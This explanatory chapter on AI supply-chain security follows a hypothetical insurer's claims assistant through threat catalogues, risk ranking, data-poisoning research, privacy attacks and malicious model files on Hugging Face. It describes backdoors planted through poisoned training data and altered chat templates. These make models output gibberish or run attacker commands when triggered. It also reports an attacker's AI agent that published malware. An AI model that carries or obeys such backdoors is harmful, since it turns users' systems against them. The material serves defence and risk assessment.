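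Catalogues can help an analyst find attacks that STRIDE or an attack tree missed. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of ordinary intrusions, and groups attackers' techniques by the aims they serve. ATLAS is good for checking whether a known attack could work on one's own system, and for planning tests that imitate it. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, object that it relies on documented attacks, so it will tend to lag behind new ones. ATLAS also doesn't identify which of the insurer's own assets matter.

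NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning defines the main attacks on models, including poisoning, evasion (altering an input so that the model errs) and attempts to extract private training data, and it outlines defences. The insurer and the contractor could use its definitions to make sure they mean the same thing by "poisoning". NIST does not present the terms as exhaustive. Chang and colleagues find the taxonomy weaker on governance and day-to-day operation, so it offers little help in deciding, for example, who approves a new gateway release.

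OWASP's development-time chapter is the most practical of the four for the contractor's part of the work. It covers poisoning, leaks and theft during development and lists controls against them, such as keeping data preparation, training and application development in separate environments with separate access. It also recommends giving retrieved documents the same protection as training data. The chapter deals with the engineering environment and the supply chain, so the insurer would need other parts of the AI Exchange to address a claimant who writes a manipulative letter.

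Cisco, which makes network equipment and sells AI security products, has the most detailed list for supply chains. Chang and colleagues give 22 threat types in four groups:

- Seven concern files and formats, such as code that runs when a program loads a model.
- Five concern changes to the model itself, such as poisoned training data or altered weights.
- Five concern dependencies and distribution, such as packages with misleading names or a compromised release pipeline.
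- Five concern what happens at runtime, such as unauthorised network access.

The report's description of the last group lists six, which would bring the total to 23. The insurer could compare this list with its map in an afternoon. The list has no entry for tampered hardware, or for a provider withdrawing or changing a hosted model for business reasons, which can happen without an attacker. Cisco's framework covers tampering with a retrieval corpus elsewhere.

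Chang and colleagues also compared their framework with the others on seven points. They gave their own full marks on all seven and rated ATLAS, NIST and OWASP's top-ten lists "partial" on supply chains. Their ratings may be biased because a company was assessing its competitors, but Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues found a similar weakness in other methods. They applied three threat-modelling methods designed for AI to the small firm's system, which used a hosted language model to process customers' emails and write market reports. They compared the results with OWASP's ten main risks for language-model applications. All three methods found data and model poisoning, and two found prompt injection, but none found a supply-chain threat.

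The result comes from a single system, and the researchers examined only the processes that used a language model and the data flowing in and out of them. They left a threat unmatched when its OWASP category was unclear. But they note that none of the methods had symbols or threat lists for things like third-party libraries, so nothing in the instructions would have reminded an analyst to consider them. The insurer can avoid this problem by drawing the delivery diagram before opening any catalogue.

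### Ranking the insurer's threats

The insurer now has a long list of threats and must decide which to deal with first. Three of them are enough to show the arithmetic. All the figures below are assumptions, and "malicious dependency" covers the gateway and every package it brings with it.

| Threat | Chance per year | Loss if it happens | Average loss per year | Response | Owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
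| Malicious dependency | 4% | $1.5 million | $60,000 | Review each release before installing it | Head of engineering |
| Poisoned model | 1% | $4 million | $40,000 | Test each delivered model and keep the previous one | Head of claims |
| Breach at the provider | 2% | $1 million | $20,000 | Remove names and medical details before sending | Data protection officer |

If the threats are independent, the chance of escaping all three in a year is the product of the chances of escaping each one. The chance that at least one happens is therefore

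1 − 0.99 × 0.96 × 0.98 ≈ 6.9%.

An analysis of the model alone would give 1%. If the insurer's reviews halve the chance of a malicious dependency to 2%, the total falls to about 4.9%. Eliminating the poisoned model would lower it only to about 5.9%, but would save more money, an average of $40,000 a year compared with $30,000 for halving the dependency threat. The insurer has to decide whether it cares more about avoiding incidents or limiting losses.

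The calculation assumes that one incident doesn't change the likelihood of the others. This is doubtful, because the same release pipeline installs both the model and the gateway, so somebody who stole a pipeline engineer's password could tamper with both. Without that assumption, the total could be as low as 4%, if the less likely threats occur only in years when a malicious dependency does too, or as high as 7%, if no two ever occur in the same year.

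The total doesn't change much, but the chance of a double failure can change much more. If the two were independent, a poisoned model and a malicious dependency would coincide in 0.04% of years, or once in 2,500. With a shared password, they could coincide in up to 1% of years, or once in a hundred.

Every request to the local or hosted model passes through the gateway, so a malicious gateway release could compromise both at once. If the insurer counts on the hosted model as a backup and overlooks this, it might calculate that a poisoned local model and a breach at the provider would coincide in only 0.02% of years. If the whole 4% came from malicious gateway releases, the risk of losing both models would be about 200 times that estimate. Beyer asks whether two "independent" vendors are really independent, and the insurer should ask the same about its two models. The provider might, for instance,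 have built the hosted model from the same open weights as the local one.

The percentages are also guesses. If every one is three times too high, the true total is about 2.3%, and if every one is three times too low, it is about 20%. That makes the total too uncertain to use as a budget forecast. The ranking stays the same in both cases, because multiplying every chance by the same number doesn't change their order.

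The ranking is less reliable when only one guess is wrong. The chance of a poisoned model is probably the hardest of the three to estimate, since victims may never notice the poisoning. If that chance is actually 2%, the average loss doubles to $80,000 and the poisoned model moves to the top. An analyst can try a few plausible changes like this and treat two threats as equally urgent if they keep swapping places.

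All the responses in the table reduce a threat. The insurer could instead eliminate the threat of a provider breach by giving up the hosted model, but staff would then have to settle claims by hand whenever the local model failed. If it keeps the provider, some risk will remain even after it removes the names, and it should record how much it has accepted. Contract terms can shift part of the cost to the provider or the contractor.

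### What developers report and what researchers study

Nguyen and colleagues' study of developers' discussions offers a rough check on a threat list like the insurer's. The researchers started from 687,653 models on Hugging Face, found 8,972 links between Hugging Face and GitHub projects, and collected about 2.2 million discussions. They labelled 753 security posts by hand, about half from each site, and could give a post several labels.

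| Theme | Problems | Solutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System and software | 945 | 369 |
| External tools and ecosystem | 339 | 289 |
| Model | 164 | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 6 |

The most common group, with 325 labels, was incompatibility between files, frameworks or packages, which can make a system crash. Many of those problems probably involved no attacker. Without those 325 labels, software would still have the most, with 620. Fewer than 0.1% of the security discussions mentioned an entry in the official catalogue of known vulnerabilities, so an analyst who consults only that catalogue will miss most of the security problems developers discuss. The study covers open-source projects, and a company that rents a closed model may have different problems.

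*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compares the attacks in academic papers with conditions in companies, using a survey of 271 AI practitioners conducted between April and July 2023. It concludes that all six of the most-studied attacks are possible in practice, but that researchers often give the attacker too much access. In 13 of the 16 poisoning papers it considered, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. Fewer than 11% of respondents took that share of their data from public sources, and 71.6% said third parties had no access to their training data.

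Those answers are less reassuring than they seem because almost half of the respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned models made by others, and an attacker can tamper with such a model earlier in the supply chain without the victim's data. The insurer also fine-tunes a model made by others. It might also answer that no third party can reach its training data, forgetting that the contractor has all 40,000 claims.

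According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), most research on attacks concerns evasion, while practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) also found that poisoning was the AI threat companies feared most, though they were still very concerned about traditional security. Concern may also depend on a person's training. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed only 12 professionals and found that concern about attacks on AI was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning.

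Despite the fear of poisoning, data integrity problems account for just 29 of the 1,525 labels in the developers' posts. This low count doesn't show that poisoning is rare, because developers can discuss only what they notice. The insurer should therefore keep the poisoned model on its list and mark the 1% as a weak estimate.

### Common failures

Many maps leave out components that nobody chose directly. The gateway has one row in the insurer's table, but it may bring in dozens of transitive packages, each with its own maintainers. In the 48-project system described earlier, transitive packages outnumbered direct dependencies by more than two to one. Models can also be built from other models, and the Coalition for Secure AI wants developers to document the pre-trained models and checkpoints used to build each new one. If the insurer's base model is itself a fine-tuned copy of another, a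 backdoor could come from a publisher missing from the map. Engineers should generate the package list from the installed system, because a list written from memory will include only the packages they remember choosing. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues suggest that future tools could also draw parts of the diagram automatically from such lists.

Maps also go out of date. *Auspex* (2025), which presents an AI tool for threat modelling, lists a known limitation of the practice: teams typically analyse a system only once, during design or development. Suppose that six months after launch, the insurer lets the assistant pay claims under $500 without a handler. The old map still shows a person approving every payment, and the ranking is still based on that person catching a tampered recommendation. Teams should therefore review the affected rows whenever there is a new version, supplier or permission.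 A last-checked date beside each row would show which ones nobody has reviewed for a year.

The last common failure is listing threats without assigning owners. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* says that listing threats without analysing countermeasures gives "a list nobody can act on". Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues asked seven of the small firm's developers what would make them adopt the methods, and their answers included clear ownership and a link to the ticketing system they already used to track their work.

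Ownership is easier to settle when the right people take part from the start. In the analysis described in *SecMLOps* (2026), a security engineer led the sessions, an architect mapped the system and a data scientist identified weaknesses specific to the model. The insurer should also invite whoever manages the contractor. Otherwise the security team and the contract manager may each assume that the other has checked how the contractor stores the claims.

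## Data: who can change it, read it and inspect it

The insurer's table listed claims staff and its contractor as the only people who could write to the 40,000 past claims. It left out the claimants, who have no password but whose letters are in those files and so are part of the training data. Even this indirect write access makes poisoning possible. Read access can expose what the data contain, either through the files or through a model trained on them. Inspection access lets the insurer or an auditor find out whether poisoning or exposure has happened.

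### How a few examples can change a model

Each training example shifts the weights a little, so true examples counteract most false ones. If one web page names the wrong capital of Australia, training on thousands of others shifts the weights back. A backdoor largely avoids this correction because the attacker pairs a rare phrase with an unusual output. The phrase hardly occurs anywhere else, so almost no clean example contradicts the pairing.

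Some attackers don't want a trigger. They may want a model to favour one company or simply to work badly, and in those cases their poisoned examples do compete with the clean ones.

### Getting poison into web data

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an attacker could get poisoned data into a training set. Hundreds of earlier papers had studied what an attacker could do with a poisoned dataset. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. When a domain name expires, whoever buys it decides what later users will download from it. The researchers called this split-view poisoning, because the curator and the user see different images at the same address. They calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two popular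 datasets, LAION-400M or COYO-700M. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images.

Carlini and colleagues also described frontrunning poisoning. Wikipedia publishes periodic snapshots of its articles, and at the time it copied them in a predictable order. An attacker could edit an article just before it was copied, and the edit would stay in the snapshot even if a volunteer reversed it minutes later. Without making any edits themselves, they estimated that 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles could be poisoned this way, though they expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attack well below that.

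The maintainers of six of the ten datasets in the study have since published hashes of the images, and the researchers added a hash check to the most popular download tool. The check stops split-view poisoning for anyone who uses it, but it also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing or re-encoding, which websites often make. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset downloaded in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. A strict check would therefore have discarded about 62% of the images still available.

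Text crawled from the open web has no original version to compare it with. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment posted under someone else's web page would reach a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the comments they inserted into saved copies of such pages, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters of an open training pipeline. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate of 0.13% of crawled pages. Inserting text through advertisements failed because the usual crawler saves a page before its advertisements load.

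At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would need to comment on roughly 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated tools. The number 250 comes from an experiment whose poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. These comments averaged 37.5 words, so an attacker might need many more than 250. The estimate is also based on a single filtering pipeline and does not account for websites' defences against automated posting.

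It is less clear whether anyone has done this. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. NCSC-NZ states that joint reporting has since confirmed that adversaries are poisoning training data, and links to May 2025 guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies from the United States, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. That guidance describes poisoning as something malicious actors do, but it names no incident, and its account of web-scale datasets relies on Carlini and colleagues' research. An analyst can call the attack feasible and cheap, but has little basis for estimating how often it happens.

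### A fixed count or a fixed share

If an attacker needs only a fixed number of training documents, a larger dataset does not protect the model. An attacker who needs 250 documents needs 0.000025% of a billion-document dataset and 0.0000025% of one with ten billion. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed a certain share of the data, which made large models look safer, because 0.01% of a billion documents is 100,000 and 0.01% of ten billion is a million.

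In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published evidence that an attacker needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned samples to compromise a language model. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), they trained models of four sizes from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per weight, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

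| Weights in the model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 resulting combinations three times, producing 72 models.

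The study compared the perplexity of the models' output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 already meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not work reliably. The backdoor appeared at a similar point in training regardless of model size.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers trained an existing model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. When they continued training on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened.

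Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only simple behaviours, that their largest model is small by current standards, and that they did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. More complex behaviours may need more data. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one backdoor under one set of conditions, and an analyst should not treat 249 documents as safe. The broader finding, that more clean data gives little protection, has better support because it held in several different experiments.

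The result also held for fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how well a given number of poisoned examples worked, and the pattern was the same when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo over the internet. The insurer therefore can't assume that 40,000 honest claims will cancel the effect of a few hundred dishonest ones. In these experiments, however, the attacker wrote both the request and the answer. The insurer's contractor could do that, but a claimant writes only the letter and would need staff to supply the reply the claimant wants.

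General damage behaves differently. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models became on clean text as the poisoned share grew. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, approximately followed a power law,

Δ ≈ C ε^a,

where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. Both drifted with the model's size and the length of training. Under this law, spreading the same poison through more clean text reduces the damage. An attacker who wants to ruin a model therefore needs a substantial share of its data, and ordinary quality tests will probably reveal the result. A backdoor needs far less, and the same tests will miss it.

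### Harm beyond gibberish

Poisoned data can do more harm through an AI agent, which acts on what it writes, than through a model that only writes gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor still made the agent download and run a program from the attacker, who could later change that program without touching the model again.

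One trigger was ordinary text that a user's own request might contain. With this trigger, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 51.9% and 13.1% for the two smaller agents. With a rare string that an attacker has to place where the agent will read it, the rate for the largest agent was 10.5%. Without a trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples. Before the later training, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one, so a buyer who checked only the scores would not have noticed the poisoning.

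These attacks needed many more poisoned documents than Souly and colleagues' gibberish attack did. In the sparsest test, 2,500 poisoned documents made up 0.0005% of the training data, which implies about 500,000 at 0.1%. The rare-string trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in that test. That figure comes from one training run and is noisy, since the trigger worked on only 0.8% of prompts in a run with 20 times as much poison. Hu and colleagues did not test the more effective ordinary-text trigger at these low rates.

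Fine-tuning on clean conversations removed most of the poison's effect in experiments by Graf and colleagues. The poison had no trigger and praised one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When it made up 0.1% of the training data, a model with 1.3 billion weights chose the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning cut this gap from 19 percentage points to less than 3.

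The two studies planted different behaviours, so they don't contradict each other. Hu and colleagues' comparison of two kinds of poisoned document suggests one reason for the different results. When the documents imitated conversations, the ordinary-text trigger worked only 3.2% of the time in their largest agent. The 92.7% came from documents that stated the harmful rule in plain prose, as if it were a fact. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations can overwrite a pattern of response but may never correct a false claim the model has learned. The insurer therefore can't treat fine-tuning on good claims letters as evidence that earlier poisoning has gone.

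### Documents and feedback added after launch

If somebody changes the appeal deadline from 60 days to 6 in a single policy document in the retrieval corpus, the next claimant who asks about appeals may receive the wrong deadline if the search returns that document. Cesarano and Monperrus note that operators often update such a corpus continuously and independently of the model, so a check at launch soon goes out of date.

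Staff can reverse this kind of tampering more easily than poisoned training. Once they restore the document and rebuild the search index, which may still hold passages from the tampered version, new letters should be correct, whereas deleting a poisoned training example leaves its effect in the weights. Staff also need a record of which passages went into which letters so they know whom to contact. The insurer could keep every earlier version of its policy documents and require a second person to approve changes.

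Data from daily use can also become training data. Systems commonly log requests, retrieved passages and replies, along with feedback such as ratings or how heavily a user edited a draft. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, developers use these records both to fine-tune models and to build tests for new versions. If a claims handler approves a manipulated draft, the system may store it as an example of good work, and the same error could then enter both the training data and the test meant to catch it. Under the May 2025 guidance, organisations should protect user feedback as strictly as training data and repeat their validation whenever they add it. The insurer could also reserve test cases that experienced staff have written and that logged data cannot change.

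That guidance gives a rule of thumb for interpreting a decline in a model's performance. A gradual decline probably means that real-world conditions no longer match the training data, and an abrupt one is more likely to mean an attack. The rule could help detect clumsy tampering, but it won't reveal a dormant backdoor, and a patient attacker could add bad feedback slowly so that the decline looks gradual.

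### What a model can reveal about its data

The contractor can open the files of past claims, and so can anyone who breaks into its storage. People who can use only the finished model may still learn something about the data, in three main ways.

Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Models tend to assign higher probability to text they were trained on than to similar text they were not, so an attacker compares the model's probability for the record with its probability for similar text. Membership alone can be sensitive. If the insurer had trained a model only on disability claims, knowing that someone's file was included would reveal that they had made a disability claim.

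The reliability of a flag from such a test depends heavily on what share of the people on the attacker's list are in the data, so a claimed success rate means little without that share. Suppose a test flags 80% of people who are in the data and 10% of people who are not. If 50 of the 1,000 people on the list are in the data, the test flags 40 of them and 95 others, so about 30% of its flags are right. If 500 are in the data, it flags 400 of them and 50 others, so about 89% of its flags are right.

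In model inversion, an attacker uses a model's outputs to infer general features of the training data, such as what a typical rejected claimant looks like. Training-data extraction reveals the most, because the attacker gets the model to reproduce actual passages. Text repeated many times in the data is at particular risk, as are distinctive strings such as policy numbers, which the model can predict only by memorizing them.

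Data masking, which replaces real details with realistic false ones, protects against all of these to some extent and also protects the files at the contractor. The insurer should mask names and policy numbers before the contractor receives them. Masked data can still identify someone. For example, a letter about the only lighthouse in the county to burn down identifies its owner even without a name.

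Differential privacy guarantees that including or leaving out any one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is the privacy budget. Developers achieve this by adding a measured amount of noise during training. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7, so an attacker who began with even odds that a claim was in the data could become at most 73% sure. With ε = 5, the limit is over 99%, so the guarantee is very weak. A buyer should therefore ask for the value of ε, and whether "one record" means one claim or everything about one person. A smaller ε needs more noise, which tends to make the model less accurate.

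None of this protects a retrieval corpus, which is meant to supply the model with exact text. If the corpus contains past letters, the assistant might quote one claimant's letter to another. The insurer should have the search program exclude files that the current claimant is not allowed to see, because prompt injection could override an instruction to the model to keep them secret.

### What an inspector can test

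An auditor might receive anything from the complete training data to a web page for asking the model questions. Each arrangement supports different conclusions.

| Access | What the auditor can test | What may escape |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All the data, with records of their origin | Every known bad source or phrase; duplicates; unusual documents; whether a given person's file is present | Poison that reads like ordinary text |
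| Random samples | Overall quality; problems that affect a large share | Rare poison |
| A search tool | Particular names, phrases and sources | Anything the auditor doesn't think to search for |
| The model's weights | Internal signs of certain backdoors; behaviour on chosen inputs | Backdoors with an unexpected purpose; where a problem came from |
| Questions to the model only | Behaviour on chosen inputs | Triggers that nobody tries |

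Random sampling works well for finding poisoned data in small datasets but badly in huge ones. If 250 of the insurer's 40,000 claims were poisoned, a random sample of 500 would have about a 96% chance of containing at least one. If 250 of a billion web documents were poisoned, a sample of a million would have only a 22% chance, and the auditor would need to sample about 12 million to reach 95%. The auditor would also have to recognise the poisoned document.

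Search access suits an auditor who already suspects a specific problem, such as data from a website reported as compromised. It also lets outsiders check a published dataset, as Stanford researchers did when they found illegal images in LAION-5B. But anyone who can search private claims for a name can learn whether that person made a claim, so inspection access can turn into read access. The insurer could run an auditor's searches itself and return only counts, but the auditor would then have to trust the insurer to run them honestly.

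Many defences assume more access than a deployer has. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) divides them by stage. Developers can remove suspicious examples before training or reduce their influence during it. Defences applied after training typically need the model's weights and a small set of clean data. For people who cannot change the model, *BhashaGuard* (2026), which concerns Hindi-language models, adds the option of removing suspicious words from its inputs. That might catch a rare string, but an ordinary-text trigger like Hu and colleagues' contains little that looks suspicious.

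*ToxScreen* (2026) considers an auditor who has the weights but none of the training data. People studying an open-weight model are normally in this position, and a provider can be too if an attacker deletes the poisoned files. The study's auditor knows what kind of attack to look for, which is a considerable advantage. The insurer might know to look for false advice about appeals, but it can't list every harmful behaviour that someone might have planted.

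If the insurer has only a provider's published summary of the training data, it can ask better questions but can't test any of these things. It should record which kind of access each finding rests on, because a search of all 40,000 claims and a test in which the model answered 500 questions correctly give different grounds for reporting "no poisoning found".

### Quarantine, filters, hashes and lineage

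The May 2025 guidance lists ten practices for protecting AI data. Several are standard security work, such as encryption, access control and secure deletion. The others deal with data that come from elsewhere.

Organisations should first quarantine outside data on an isolated system and scan it with automated tools. NCSC-NZ advises moving data to internal systems only after these checks. Waiting can help by itself. Carlini and colleagues estimated that if Wikipedia held each snapshot for a day instead of five minutes, volunteers would catch 90% of malicious edits in time, up from 50%. The insurer could likewise hold new policy documents for a day while a colleague reads them.

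Filtering removes duplicates, unusual documents and text from untrusted sources, but ordinary quality filters were not designed to detect attacks. The filters in Graf and colleagues' study passed 5.5% of documents with planted comments and 7.2% of those with natural ones, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. They suggest removing comments before extracting a page's text, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. Even a good filter can still fail if an attack needs only a fixed number of documents. If an attacker gets 10,000 documents into a crawl and the filter removes 95% of them, 500 remain, twice the number that sufficed for Souly and colleagues' backdoor. According to *Phantom Transfer* (2026), poisoning can survive defences applied to the data.

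Some of the agencies' other advice needs updating or qualifying:

- The May 2025 guidance recommends adding clean data to outnumber poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues' results, published five months later, suggest that this does little against a backdoor, although further clean training after the poisoning may weaken it.
- For crawled data, the guidance suggests trusting an item only if it appears on many websites. This raises an attacker's costs, but someone who can post comments automatically on many sites could imitate such agreement.
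- NCSC-NZ suggests training several models on different data and comparing them. On ordinary inputs, a model with a backdoor may agree with all the others.
- The guidance wants suppliers to certify that their data are free from known compromised material. The word "known" matters, because nobody can certify the absence of poison that nobody has found.

*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) identifies similar weaknesses in defences for fine-tuning data. One method for filtering out trigger words works only for classification, where each example has a label. Some other defences need a clean model or advance knowledge of the behaviour the attacker wants. The insurer's drafting model is fine-tuned on examples without class labels, so it would need a different method from the trigger-word filter.

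A matching hash doesn't rule out tampering that happened before the hash was computed. If a dishonest employee at the contractor adds 250 false claims on Monday and the contractor computes the hash on Tuesday, the insurer will still find a match when it receives the files on Wednesday. A Wikipedia snapshot that captured a well-timed malicious edit would also pass. To reduce this risk, the insurer can hash the claims before sending them and require the contractor to explain every later difference.

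Lineage records extend this idea to the data's whole history, showing where each item came from, who changed it and when, and which models were trained on it. The agencies recommend keeping these records in a signed ledger where people can add entries but cannot remove them without detection. A cropped image or corrected claim becomes a new entry beside the old one. If the ledger fails its signature check before a training run, the guidance tells developers to stop and audit the database.

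Data with a complete lineage record can still be poisoned, because an honest employee may log a document without knowing that it is harmful. The records are mainly useful after someone discovers bad data. If the insurer learns that one repair firm submitted false reports for two years, it can use the records to identify the affected claims and every model trained on them, then retrain those models without the false reports. Without the records, it might have to treat every model it had trained in those two years as suspect.

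## Models obtained from others

The claims assistant's base model came from a public hub, where a stranger can publish a file as easily as a well-known company can. The file may run code on the machine that loads it. It may not be the model it is labeled as. Or it may be a working model with a backdoor in its weights.

Each of these threats needs its own check. A malware scanner can find a hidden program but can't tell whether the weights contain a backdoor. Checking the publisher's identity exposes an imitation, but not a backdoor that an employee of the real publisher planted. Questioning the model for a week may not reveal a hidden program in the same download.

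### Code that runs on loading

Many model files use pickle, Python's general format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and the loading program carries them out. Those instructions can start other programs, so whoever wrote the file can run code on the computer that loads it. The heise online article *Hugging Face* describes two malicious models that the scanners on Hugging Face, the largest model hub, failed to flag. One scanner apparently did not recognise the file as a pickle.

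The safetensors format removes this danger from the weights. It holds only arrays of numbers, called tensors, and a description of them, so the loader has no instructions to run. The loader also rejects a file with extra data after the declared tensors, as Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*.

A model's repository can still contain harmful code outside the weights. A model with an unusual design may need Python code that the standard loading library lacks, which the publisher then includes in the repository. The library runs this code only if the user turns on an option to trust it, and the code can then do anything the user can do. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom loading code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%, and in about 46,000 repositories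 across five platforms. Almost all of that code may be benign. A deployer can usually avoid the risk by choosing a model that doesn't need custom code.

In the discussions that Siddiq and colleagues read, many developers wrongly thought the option only let the library load descriptive information. None of the five platforms fully isolated such code while it ran.

A case from 24 November 2026 shows why safetensors alone would not have been enough protection. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), an attacker's AI agent published a fake Llama model whose settings file pointed to malicious Python code. The code would run before the library read any weights for anyone who had switched on the trust option. The code first ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's passwords. Five hours later the same account, under a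 new name, published a model with no weights, and the hub showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and the security company JFrog found no sign of another victim.

### The chat template

A chat model takes each conversation in a particular layout, with markers that separate the standing instructions, the user's words and the earlier replies. The chat template is a small program that produces this layout before every reply. Because the template can add text when a condition is met, an attacker who alters it can change the model's behaviour without changing its weights.

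In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered the templates of 18 models so that a trigger phrase in the user's message made the template insert a hidden instruction. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% when the phrase was present and did not measurably change when it was absent. Hugging Face's scans did not flag the altered templates. Filters on the user's input could not help because the instruction came from the template.

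The attack used GGUF, a format that packs weights, settings and template into one file and is popular for running quantized models locally. With safetensors, the template is usually in a separate file, which can be attacked in the same way.

Comparing a template with the original publisher's version is a practical defence. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face but only 3,130 distinct templates. The backdoor added fewer than ten lines to templates that may run to hundreds, so a person reading one could easily miss it, but comparison software would show the extra lines at once.

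### The scan of 3.27 million repositories

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün's project, Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. It found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. The models had been downloaded 2,428 times by the next day.

One account had published two "uncensored" models, advertised as never refusing requests. Each file had a Windows program for controlling the victim's computer attached after the last tensor, in a part of the file that GGUF loaders don't read. The altered template made the model begin every reply with a command that, if the user ran it, would unpack and start the program. The other account's three models targeted AI agents. Whenever the user's message contained a common phrase, their template inserted a false instruction to download and run a script.

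ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) adds that loading these files did nothing by itself. A user had to run the command, or an agent had to have permission to run one. The first account had uploaded its models with clean templates and replaced those templates on 26 November, so an earlier check would have found nothing wrong.

The "2400+ Victims" in the title of Düzgün's report is an upper limit. Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, and 1,946 of the downloads were of the first account's two models. Copies downloaded before 26 November contained the program but not the template that would lead users to start it.

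Five malicious models in 3.27 million repositories is about one in 650,000. That rate is too low for someone choosing a GGUF model, because only 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF files, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). Among those, the rate is about one in 45,000. Malspark's tool looks for malicious templates and hidden data, not for backdoors in weights, and the count excludes models that the hub had already removed.

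Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reported an identical file with 173 downloads on Ollama, another source of models. The file's hash matched that of a file in Düzgün's analysis.

### False identity

In May 2026 a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes how the attacker copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including the link to the real documentation. The attacker added an instruction for users to run a script, which downloaded a program that stole passwords from Windows computers.

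The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, a security company, considers the numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that looked automatically generated, following one of two patterns. A model's popularity is therefore weak evidence of its origin. The download count also doesn't measure the number of victims, because nobody knows how many real people ran the script.

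Even the correct account name can lead to the wrong model. A model's address on a hub normally consists of an account name and a model name. If the owner deletes the account and the hub lets someone else register the name, that person can publish a different model at the old address. Programs that still use that address will then download the new model. An expired web domain creates the same problem for image datasets. The insurer can protect itself by keeping its own copy of the approved file, or by requesting an exact version by its identifier instead of the newest one.

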